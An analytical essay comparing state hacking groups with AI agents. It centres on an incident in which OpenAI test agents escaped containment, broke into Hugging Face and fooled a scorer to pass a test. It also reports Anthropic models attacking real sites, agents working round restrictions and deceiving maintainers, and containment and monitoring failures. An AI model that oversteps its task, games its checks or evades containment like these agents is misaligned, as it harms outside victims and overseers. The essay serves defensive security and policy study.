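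Trade coverage such as SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* soon discussed Anthropic's incident alongside OpenAI's, but the agents were in quite different positions. Anthropic's models had been told something false about where they were. If a model truly believes that a company's server is part of an exercise, attacking it is part of the task, and the people who set up the test are mostly to blame. OpenAI's agents did not have that excuse, because they knew Hugging Face was a real company when they went looking for it, and many recognised that their task did not cover it.

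Anthropic found that its models discounted evidence that the systems were real, so its cases fall somewhere between an honest mistake and a knowing violation. A careful person who had been told it was a simulation would stop and ask after seeing a real company's customer records.

In October, Anthropic described more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so these incidents resemble OpenAI's more than the four earlier ones do. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

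### A failure of containment or of alignment?

These incidents can be read as failures of containment, because the developers ran capable hacking agents in environments with a way out, or as failures of alignment, because the agents pursued something their developers did not want. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It still calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models.

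Plenty of evidence points to a failure of containment. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a service that could reach the internet. Staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic's four cases could not have happened without the mistaken internet connection. If isolation had worked at either company, its models would not have harmed anyone outside.

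Weak containment explains how the agents were able to get out, but not why they did. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July and closed the known routes out, but new agents found another within a day of the tests restarting. The agents had clear instructions about which method to use, often recognised that they were breaking them, and continued anyway. Cheating and probing had also increased during training, before any of these agents reached Hugging Face, as one would expect if training had taught the behaviour.

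OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. All three probably contributed. But three other developers reported break-ins during tests in the same year, which makes the outlier explanation less convincing, even if the circumstances differed.

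Misalignment therefore better explains why the Hugging Face attack began, and weak containment better explains why it got so far. In Anthropic's four cases, the two explanations are more evenly balanced because the models had been misinformed.

The agents' misalignment was limited. The published evidence shows them trying to beat a test and helping one another do so, with no sign that they wanted lasting control of Hugging Face or meant to damage it. They obtained passwords, administrator rights and a base outside OpenAI to beat the test. This is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

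OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary and comes from the company whose products it favours. If it holds, an ordinary user's agent is far less likely to attack outside systems than one under test. But even a hundredth of the original rate might be too high for a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. At Hugging Face, a single agent found the exposed credentials and later the first way in, and hundreds of others followed within hours.

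## What separates the two threats?

An APT attacks a chosen victim for a government's purposes, and other governments can threaten or punish those responsible. A directed agent serves the purposes of the people who run it, so it differs from an APT mainly in pace, noise and cost. An undirected agent is a different kind of problem because nobody wanted the break-in. The victim has little way to foresee the attack. Only the people who built or ran the agent can be threatened with punishment, and courts have yet to settle the legal grounds for punishing them.

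### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes every step of an intrusion by four features: an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. When Volt Typhoon breaks into a utility, the group is the adversary and the utility is the victim. The capability might be an administrator's stolen password, and the infrastructure is the hijacked routers that relay the group's traffic.

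The lines connecting the four features give the model its name and much of its usefulness. An analyst who knows one feature can look for those next to it, for example by checking which other organisations a suspicious server has contacted. Analysts also record their confidence in each feature separately. They may be sure which server an intruder used but not who was using it, as CERT Polska was after the Polish attacks.

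"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" (Caltagirone et al.) divides the adversary into an operator, who does the hacking, and a customer, who benefits from it. The two can be the same person, or a contractor and the ministry that pays it. A directed agent takes over much of the operator's work, but there is still a customer. An undirected agent is an operator without a customer. For example, OpenAI was running the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it gained nothing from it.

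The table compares the three on the points that matter most. It describes known cases, which may not be typical of undiscovered ones.

| Feature | APT | Directed agent | Undirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary: purpose | Intelligence, or the means to cause disruption later | Whatever its operators want | Completing a task that did not call for a break-in |
| Victim: choice of target | Particular organisations | People usually choose the first targets; agents may add others | Whoever seems to have something useful for the task |
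| Capability: time | Often months or years | Hours to weeks | Hours to days |
| Capability: stealth | Usually high | Usually low | Usually low |
| Capability: coordination | Staff, managers and contractors | Software that the operators set up | Arrangements the agents made among themselves |
| Infrastructure: computing power | Modest needs | Constant access to an AI model | Constant access to an AI model, which the developer or owner supplies |
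| Response to deterrence | Possible, through the state and its staff | Possible, through the operators | None known in the agent; possible in its developer or owner |

### Where the model breaks down

Bollinger and colleagues wrote their Diamond Model profiles of uncontrolled AI in June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. They had no confirmed case, so they relied on published research and 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigation and AI safety. They left out agents directed by a human because they regarded the human as the threat and the AI as a tool.

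For an agent that escapes and gathers resources, they found that the model breaks down in three places:

- Analysts normally map an intruder's associates and communications, and an agent has none.
- They infer a person's aims from ideology or money, whereas an agent's aims depend on training that outsiders may not be able to see.
- Human campaigns take weeks or months, and an agent might gather what it needs in hours.

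The July attack supports the point about speed, but the prediction about communications was wrong, at least for agents that work in large numbers. OpenAI's agents wrote to one another constantly, and their messages were among the best evidence of what they were doing.

The AI agents' aims were only partly hidden. Hugging Face could tell from outside that they were cheating on a test, but investigators discovered the agents' interest in an imagined scorer only by reading their reasoning.

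The second profile covers an institution's own agent acting beyond what its operators intended. The model is much less useful here because there is no intrusion to analyse. The institution gave the agent its access, the harm may build up without any single incident, and the victim is also the operator. Investigators have to judge whether the agent's decisions still serve the institution, which is as much a management question as a security one.

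OpenAI's agents fit neither profile well. They escaped and took over outside computers, as in the first profile, but that profile also assumes that agents seek to preserve themselves, and there is no sign that these did. They were trying to succeed at an assigned task, as in the second profile.

One of the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed compared a rogue agent to an alien invasion. An analyst who discovers a new Russian group can draw on decades of knowledge about what Russia wants, but has nothing similar for a rogue agent. The researchers thought the comparison was too strong for an agent working inside an institution, whose objectives and permissions are on record. The July attack suggests it can also be too strong for an escaped agent. The agents' behaviour looked strange to Hugging Face, but it made sense to anyone who knew which test they were taking and how it was scored.

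### Purpose and choice of target

An APT usually stays interested in a victim after a break-in ends, so defenders who evict it should expect it to return. A directed agent returns if its operators send it. An undirected agent has a reason to return only while its task continues, although a developer may be running the same task on thousands of copies of the agent.

An attack's purpose can also help identify an AI agent. Bollinger and colleagues list state-level skill used for a trivial goal as one of the most reliable signs of an uncontrolled AI. They based this on only three interviews, but it fits the July attack well, in which about 700 agents broke into a company to do better on a test.

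An unreliable attacker can still be useful if any of many targets will do. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation and attacks 300 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the attacker can expect about three successes. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $85. At that price, 300 attempts would cost $25,500, or about $8,500 per success. Many criminals would pay that if a typical victim were worth more.

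In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled labour used to force attackers who want money to either concentrate on a few valuable victims or send the same crude attack to everyone. Agents, they argue, can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small, neglected systems, and the business can stay profitable even if most of those attacks fail. The paper argues for a policy and does not measure real attackers, and it explicitly excludes states.

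A state that needs to breach one particular utility gains little from this, because its chance of success there is 1% and breaking into three other organisations doesn't help. It could try the same utility 300 times, but those attempts would not be independent. If the first fails because the firewall has no known flaw, the next 299 will probably fail for the same reason, and each attempt gives the utility another chance to notice.

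The contrast is less sharp when a state would accept any of several targets. A government that wants to disrupt water supplies somewhere in a country might accept any of 50 utilities, and with a 1% chance of breaching each, it would have about a 39% chance of getting into at least one. The 95% figure is also too high if the 300 organisations resemble one another, because a flaw missing from one may be missing from all.

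An undirected agent's choice of target depends on its task, which a potential victim may not be able to predict. OpenAI's agents were looking for something specific, as a state would, but Hugging Face could hardly have foreseen it. A water utility can consider whether a foreign government would want to control its pumps, but it can't easily tell whether some agent has a task that might lead it to the utility's files. The agents also took over another company's application to use as a base. APTs do the same with home routers, and Caltagirone and colleagues warn that a victim in one step of an intrusion may become infrastructure in the next.

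### Time, stealth and coordination

Most of the difference in how long the two threats take comes from what the attacker wants. APTs can act quickly, and some were sending emails about the war in Iran a day after it began, but they are slow when they need lasting access. Caltagirone and colleagues contrast such persistent adversaries with "smash and grab" ones, who take what they can and do not mind losing access. Operators have mostly used agents for smash-and-grab attacks, though GTG-20006's agents helped it keep its access.

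Agents can also work without rest. An interviewee in the June study cited an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, and the intruders at Hugging Face kept going for almost twice as long. But Bollinger and colleagues rate timing as the least reliable sign of an agent, because its operator could tell it to work only during office hours and pause for lunch.

Undirected agents may have shown little stealth only because of the tasks they were given. OpenAI's agents put more effort into fooling the scorer than into hiding from Hugging Face, presumably because they thought the scorer would decide whether they passed. An agent whose task would fail if the victim noticed might hide much more carefully. Bollinger and colleagues expect some agents to give their overseers plausible explanations while concealing the full extent of their actions. They found no category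 for this behavior in ATT&CK and proposed adding one.

Coordination within an APT produces records that outsiders sometimes obtain, such as Charming Kitten's timesheets and performance reports. It also takes time and money, since managers have to divide the work and pass on what each person has learned. The operator of a system such as CyberStrikeAI leaves most of that coordination to software.

Nobody planned the coordination among OpenAI's agents, so a developer who assesses one agent at a time could underestimate what many can do together.

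### Dependence on computing power

A human intruder can work from an ordinary laptop, but an agent needs an AI model for every decision it makes. Bollinger and colleagues think model use is the best place to look for an uncontrolled agent, because the most capable models run on the computers of a small number of companies. They estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens a day, which would cost about $75, so 700 agents would cost $52,500 a day. A group of escaped agents that had to cover this cost itself would soon need a lot of money or stolen computing power.

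OpenAI's agents had no such problem because the company ran the test on its own infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore also have ended the attack by stopping the run, had it known what was happening. A company can similarly cut off attackers who use its model, as Anthropic did when it banned GTG-1002's accounts.

This dependence helps defenders much less when attackers run open-weight models themselves, as Google suspects one Chinese espionage group has done. Bollinger and colleagues accept that an agent on private hardware leaves far fewer traces for outsiders to find. A state can afford the hardware, so limited access to computing power constrains small groups and escaped agents more than it constrains an APT.

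### Recognising a group by its habits

Analysts attribute intrusions partly by comparing the intruder's techniques with published profiles of known groups, such as those in ATT&CK. Because groups share tools, a match was weak evidence even before AI agents.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could leave the traces of groups they did not belong to. They turned the ATT&CK profiles of five groups into instructions for agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, with one agent for each group: APT28, APT29 and APT44 (also called Sandworm) from Russia, APT41 from China and the Lazarus Group from North Korea. Each agent attacked a simulated company network and a simulated military network, once against each of two AI defenders, in 20 experiments of about six hours each.

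The agents broke into the company network every time and took over 2 to 12 machines. On that network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers concluded that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. If so, almost anyone could stage a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's.

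Other results in the paper, however, suggest that the agents imitated their assigned groups poorly. All 20 attacks began with the same techniques, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the same piece of the defender's security software, which none of the five profiles mentions. Differences between the groups appeared only in later stages and in a minority of the agents' actions. The paper's discussion says that the agents' traces bear "little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and calls the imitation "too generic".

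The two sets of results are compatible because the percentages give the share of an agent's techniques that appear on a group's list. Many groups use the same common techniques, so an agent can score well by doing what most intruders do. However, the agents used only 4 to 34% of the listed techniques that could have worked on the test networks. They sent almost no phishing emails, wrote no custom malware and made no effort to erase their traces. A careful investigator would notice the absence of these tactics, which several of the real groups are known for.

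The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents resemble one another than that they can pass for a particular country's spies. Even the resemblance may be partly due to the set-up, since every attacker used the same model and agent software. The researchers reproduced the results for two of the five groups in a preliminary check with different software.

The paper declares no competing interests, but seven of its eleven authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and one of the two AI defenders, and another works at the company that supplied the simulated networks. A company that sells hacking agents benefits more from the claim that they can imitate state hackers than from the finding that they are generic, which makes that finding easier to believe.

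If many attackers adopt similar agents, their techniques will be less useful for identifying them. Analysts would have to rely more on other evidence they already use, such as an intruder's servers, language and choice of victims. AI companies' records would also matter more, but outsiders can't check them, which was a weakness of Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 to the Chinese state.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that investigators look for an uncontrolled agent's lineage, meaning who built it, how they trained it and who deployed it. They expect this to become harder as the agent moves to computers of its own.

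Hugging Face struggled from the start to identify whose agents were involved, and it found out only because OpenAI made the connection itself. If the developer had kept poor records or chosen to stay silent, the case might have gone unsolved.

A mistaken attribution could have serious consequences. Schneier predicted that there would have been an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. If the victim had been a power company during a period of tension, its government might have mistaken a test gone wrong for an act of war.

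### Who can be deterred?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker likely to lose more from it than they gain. Governments try to deter state hackers with criminal charges, sanctions and the threat of retaliation. Balassone and colleagues point out that all of these depend on attribution, because a government has to know whom to punish.

Criminal charges alone have a poor record of deterring state hackers. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over Sandworm's operations, and two years later the group caused another blackout in Ukraine. The accused are safe from arrest as long as they stay in Russia. Charges still restrict where they can travel, and sanctions can cut a contractor off from foreign banks and customers, which may matter more to a company than to an intelligence officer.

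The threat of retaliation may affect what states do with their access more than whether they seek it. Volt Typhoon has spent years inside American utilities without any known attempt to disrupt them. Beijing may fear the response, or it may have had no reason to act yet.

AI agents directed by people do not change deterrence much, because the people who run them can still go to prison or lose their money. But these agents do let people without a state's resources run larger operations, and many such people may be harder to identify than a few large groups.

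No public evidence suggests that fear of punishment influences an agent. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on. Their behaviour did depend on how OpenAI had set them up, since its later tests suggest that the models are far less prone to attack outside systems when set up as they are for customers. A developer can therefore make an attack less likely by changing the agent, while a government can only put pressure on the developer.

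### Who answers for an undirected agent?

Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that spread out of control across the early internet. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had been able to prove the student's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law was not written for. Because OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that this didn't matter or that what the agents "knew" counted as the company's knowledge.

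A coalition of 15 US state attorneys general led by Iowa asked OpenAI to stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, went further by issuing a subpoena on 24 August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

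California sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state does not have to prove that the company meant to hack anyone. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices.

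In its complaint against OpenAI, California rejects the idea that the AI is to blame. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details of those incidents from investigators (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

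OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. It also said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. Other developers' experience is relevant to whether the lawsuit is fair, but it does little to answer the charge that the attack was foreseeable. The strongest evidence for that charge is that OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI has a better answer to the charge of secrecy because it let outside investigators read the agents' reasoning, though it limited what they could examine.

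The fines alone would be a weak deterrent. Smalley reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count the number of people misled, for example, and reach a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more. The case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and it does not settle who would be liable when an ordinary customer's agent breaks into a system.

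### Is an agent only a faster tool?

Some security specialists see no need for a threat model specific to AI agents. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

1. A defender uses a threat model to decide which weaknesses to fix and what to watch for.
2. Those decisions depend on how intruders get in and move around, whoever or whatever they are.
3. Agents get in and move around in the same ways as people.
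4. Agents are faster and can attack more targets, but a defender can allow for that within an existing threat model.
5. People build and launch every agent, and existing threat models already cover people.

So an agent is a faster tool in somebody's hands and needs no threat model of its own.

The third premise has strong support. Tenable found nothing new in the methods used against Taiwan, and Hugging Face accepts in its own account, as Willison summarises it, that a human could have found and used the same flaws. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* applies this reasoning by telling companies to treat which flaws and missing controls let the attack succeed as the fundamental question.

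The fourth premise is reasonable, but attack speed complicates it. Hugging Face concluded that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses a bigger problem for defenders. A flaw that was safe to leave for a month when only people were looking for it may need fixing in a day, which some organisations can't do. This is still a difference of degree between the two threats.

The last premise is the weakest, because launching an agent is not the same as launching an attack. Existing threat models cover people who want to break in, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) asks what happens when agents behave "less like a tool and more like an autonomous intrusion path". The reply to the first argument develops that thought:

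1. A threat model also helps an organisation judge whether it is a likely target, and helps governments decide whom to deter.
2. Both uses assume an attacker who wants something and weighs the cost of getting it.
3. When an undirected agent breaks in, no person wanted the attack, and the agent is not known to weigh the risk of punishment.
4. The victim therefore has no attacker's motive to assess in advance, and the government has no attacker to deter.
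5. The people best placed to prevent the attack are the agent's developer and owner, and a threat model that lists only attackers leaves them out.

Undirected agents would then need an entry of their own, one that starts from the tasks, tools and access that people give to agents.

An organisation preparing for an agent like OpenAI's has to plan for both an accident and an opponent. The July attack can be seen as an accident, which would put it in a safety plan alongside fires and chemical leaks. California's complaint takes much this view, treating the attack as a foreseeable result of careless testing. The comparison works well for assigning blame but is less useful to the organisation under attack because, unlike a leak, OpenAI's agents looked for another way round when they were blocked.

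The first argument fits nearly all the directed cases. People ran GTG-20006's intrusions closely, and they chose the Taiwanese government as a target even if the agents picked some of the systems. The argument fits the unattended system that Google found less well. Its builders wanted the break-ins and a court could punish them, but once running, the system may have needed no further human decisions.

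The reply best fits the Hugging Face attack and the agent that tried to deceive two software maintainers during AISI's test. Anthropic's four break-ins fall in between. Nobody wanted them either, but the error began with the people who had told the models that the targets were simulated.

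## Which defences work against both, and which against only one?

Most basic security measures work against both state-linked groups and AI agents, because both have to get in, gain access rights and move through a network before they can do harm. Other defences work better against one threat than the other. Defenders have to look for a quiet state group among ordinary log-ins. An agent's speed often exposes it, and the company that runs its model can sometimes cut it off. The developer of an undirected agent controls the best defences against it. AI helps defenders too, but in 2026 it found flaws much faster than people fixed them.

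| Defence | APT | Directed agent | Undirected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measures, such as least privilege | Works | Works | Works |
| Hunting for odd use of valid accounts | The main way to find it | Often too slow | Often too slow |
| Alarms for volume and pace | Rarely helps | Works unless the agent goes slowly | Works unless the agent goes slowly |
| Bans by AI companies | Helps only if the group uses their models | Works until the operators switch models | The developer can stop the run itself |
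| Isolation and monitoring by the developer | No effect | Little effect | The main defence |

### Measures that interrupt either kind of intruder

Phishing can defeat passwords and one-time codes because the victim can type them into a fake page and the attacker can then enter them on the real one. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this by responding only to the genuine site's web address. It would have protected the login of a target who believed everything in APT42's 37-day correspondence, and it works the same way against a phishing email written by an AI. Neither kind of key stops an intruder who exploits a software flaw, persuades a help desk to register a new key, or gets hired and receives a key from the employer.

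Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its job requires. It interrupts privilege escalation and lateral movement because a stolen account gives the intruder less access. Volt Typhoon found a domain administrator's credentials on one victim's firewall, which is far more access than a firewall should need. OpenAI had given many of its test agents a shared credential for an internal service, and removed it from new work only after agents had taken over the service.

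Separating office IT from operational technology (OT) interrupts lateral movement just before an intrusion becomes dangerous. The separation has to cover every connection, since the intruders in Poland reached a heat plant's controllers over a mobile data network without going through the office network. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to work out which OT each critical service depends on, and then identify where they can isolate it.

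People often publish passwords and keys by accident. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and SecurityBrief describes an attacker who entered a company's cloud systems with an exposed access token for the code-sharing site GitHub. An organisation can close this route to initial access at little cost by searching public sites for its own credentials, which it can do as easily as an attacker can. It should cancel any it finds as well as deleting the file, because somebody may already have a copy.

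Central logging preserves evidence of an attack but doesn't block it. Each machine sends a copy of its records to a separate, well-protected system, so an intruder who deletes the originals can't remove the copies. This would have helped against Volt Typhoon, which selectively deleted logs, and at the Polish heat plant, where operators erased evidence by resetting the controllers.

Manual operation limits the last stage, disruption. The US agency CISA has its own programme, CI Fortify, which asks operators to plan for an emergency in which they cannot trust their internet connection or suppliers and attackers already have a foothold in the OT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. SecurityWeek reports that the goal is to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or months, and that operators should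 regularly rehearse restoring equipment and switching to manual control. CISA also wants equipment makers to remove barriers to isolation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A controller that stops working when it loses contact with its maker's servers would be one such barrier.

Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours in 2015 because they could close the breakers by hand. In August 2026, BBC News reported that Iran-linked attackers had shut down a small British power generator for four days, according to CERT-EU, the European Union's incident-response team. The British government did not name the site, and it is not clear whether staff could have run it manually. Manual operation requires enough people who know the plant, and it does not prevent espionage.

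### Why no single measure is enough

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that least privilege, separation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose. Its own experience supports this, because its isolation depended heavily on one shared service.

Extra layers of defence can delay an agent that keeps retrying. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past a control on each attempt and tries every 22 seconds, the average interval between actions in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the attempts are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting through within 22 attempts, or about eight minutes. If it has to get past three independent controls in the same attempt, its chance per attempt falls to 0.1%, and it needs about 2,300 attempts, or 14 hours, for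 the same 90% chance.

The extra controls delay an attack by most of a day, which is only useful if somebody is watching. They also have to be independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all three, an intruder who steals that account can disable them all.

Controls can also fail unnoticed, because staff constantly change their systems and sometimes open a gap by mistake. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations continuously attack their controls with their own AI agents. The advice is sensible, although it comes from a company that sells AI models.

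### Patching against faster attacks

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, according to Otto. Earlier in the year the count was 11 a month, and in 2025 it averaged eight. Even 11 a month would make about 130 a year. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of 2025, found that the yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). August may have been unusual, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

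Flaws that already have a fix are also becoming more dangerous. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In September, it attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its monthly figures are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Eleven zero-days a month from January to July and 22 in August would add up to 99, already more than the 90 it counted in all of 2025. Google may have counted the two sets differently.

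The time between disclosure and attack is now much shorter than the time most organisations take to respond. The security company Rapid7 reported that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The credit rating company Moody's reported a median of 87 days to patch flaws known to be exploited (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If both figures applied to the same organisation, it would typically be exposed for about 11 weeks after the attacks began.

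Some attacks leave no time to patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, reports that the two PHP flaws fixed in October had leaked beforehand. Attackers were trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Even a rumour may be enough for attackers to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one from only a rough idea of what it concerned. This could weaken the usual open-source practice of discussing a flaw privately until a fix is ready.

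A water or power company may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can update a controller, so it needs to make the unpatched equipment harder to reach in the meantime. It can take the equipment off the internet, put it behind a gateway that staff can patch quickly, and allow connections only from a few machines and only when someone needs them. Patching the gateway then becomes urgent, because Volt Typhoon often entered through flaws in this kind of edge device. The company also needs a way to disconnect the gateway and keep the service running if attackers exploit a flaw before staff patch it.

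### Hunting for a quiet intruder

Fast patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside with valid credentials, so defenders have to look for someone using a real account in a way its owner would not, such as an accountant's account opening engineering diagrams or an administrator's account connecting to a pump controller from an unfamiliar machine.

An intruder's log-ins are hard to detect because innocent ones far outnumber them. If a utility had 4,000 log-ins a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would get 40 false alarms a day, or 14,600 a year. An intruder who logged in ten times a year would add only nine real alarms if the detector caught 90% of those log-ins. Ten is a plausible guess, because Volt Typhoon sometimes did little except return for new passwords.

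Hunters therefore do better to watch for the few actions an intruder can hardly avoid. If the same utility watched only the 100 daily log-ins by administrators, the false alarms would fall to one a day, which a person could investigate properly. Hunters can also check every time someone copies the central password database or opens a connection from the office network to the OT, because both are rare.

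Decoys produce even fewer false alarms, because no employee has a reason to use a fake administrator account or open a bait file. Nearly any use of one is worth investigating. Decoy files revealed the wiper at the larger Polish heat plant. Decoys should also catch agents, particularly those that try every credential they find.

CISA and its partners wrote a fact sheet on Volt Typhoon for the leaders of infrastructure companies, and published separate guidance on identifying living off the land, in which attackers use tools already on the system. Leaders control the budget for the staff and records needed to hunt for intruders, and they can easily undervalue the results because a successful hunt may find nothing.

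### Noticing an agent's pace and cutting off its model

Most agents in published cases were noisy enough to notice. Rapid scanning set off OpenAI's alarm on 27 June, and unusual activity involving accounts and access rights set off another on 19 July. Defenders can limit how many machines an account may contact or how many files it may copy in an hour, and those limits will also catch a human attacker who moves quickly.

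The alarm still has to lead to action in time. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Even minutes can be too slow. Ezra and Zhang report that agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, in a campaign that the security company GreyNoise traced to a single operator.

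Only an automatic response could work at that speed, for example by suspending an account as soon as it crosses a limit. A false alarm might lock an office worker out for an hour, but in a control room it might stop an operator from dealing with a real emergency, so utilities have good reason to automate the response on the office network first. An attacker can also tell an agent to work slowly, which would make it harder to detect this way but would give up much of its advantage.

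An AI company can stop an agent without needing access to the victim's network. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, and Google disabled accounts and other assets behind several campaigns, then used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards, according to SecurityBrief. A ban can stop attacks on many victims at once, including some who don't know they are targets. The company may also be able to identify the victims from its records.

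The operators can respond to a ban by opening new accounts or stealing someone else's. In the cloud intrusion that began with an exposed access token, the attacker switched on the victim's own AI services and requested more computing power to run them. A ban has no effect on an open-weight model running on the attacker's hardware.

The agents in GreyNoise's case ran on a cheap open-weight model, so no AI company could have stopped them by closing an account. On 31 August 2026, the operator set a few hundred of them to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. The agents built attacks on two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and broke into a first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. They compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The operator had told them to avoid 28 countries, but they ignored the list.

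### What the developer of an undirected agent has to do

When nobody has ordered an attack, the developer has the earliest chance to prevent it, first by isolating its agents. Hours after realising that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began denying its research agents all outside network access and let work resume only case by case. Starting from no access and adding what each task needs is safer than giving every agent the same connections, because an agent may use a connection in a way nobody foresaw.

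Monitoring helps little unless someone understands the alert and has the authority to stop the work. OpenAI's responders had linked the activity behind the June alert to a message board that agents were using. A week later, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still did not know the board existed, or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI says it is now centralising its incident response.

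Prompt disclosure lets victims close the routes an agent used and cancel any credentials it stole. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of linking its agents to the breach, and it had reported the flaw in the shared service to the software's maker on 6 July. But OpenAI could not send these reports until it noticed what its agents were doing, and by then Hugging Face had already evicted them.

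In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motivations. She wants minimum standards, enforced equally on all developers, so that training stops producing models inclined to cheat. Her case against relying on isolation alone is persuasive, but isolation still limits the harm in the meantime, and nobody has yet shown how to reliably remove that inclination through training.

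### What AI has done for defenders

The clearest example of AI helping during an attack comes from Hugging Face, which estimates that its AI agents reconstructed the intruders' actions in hours instead of days. After its trouble with commercial models, Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model themselves also avoids sending stolen credentials to an outside provider. Anthropic has since given additional vetted security teams access to its models with fewer safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

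The largest defensive effort is Project Glasswing, the programme under which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations. The Hacker News reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026. Most of them are hard to check from outside, because companies such as Microsoft can find and fix flaws in their own products without announcing it. Anthropic does publish figures for the open-source software it scans itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives these totals for 2 November:

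| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

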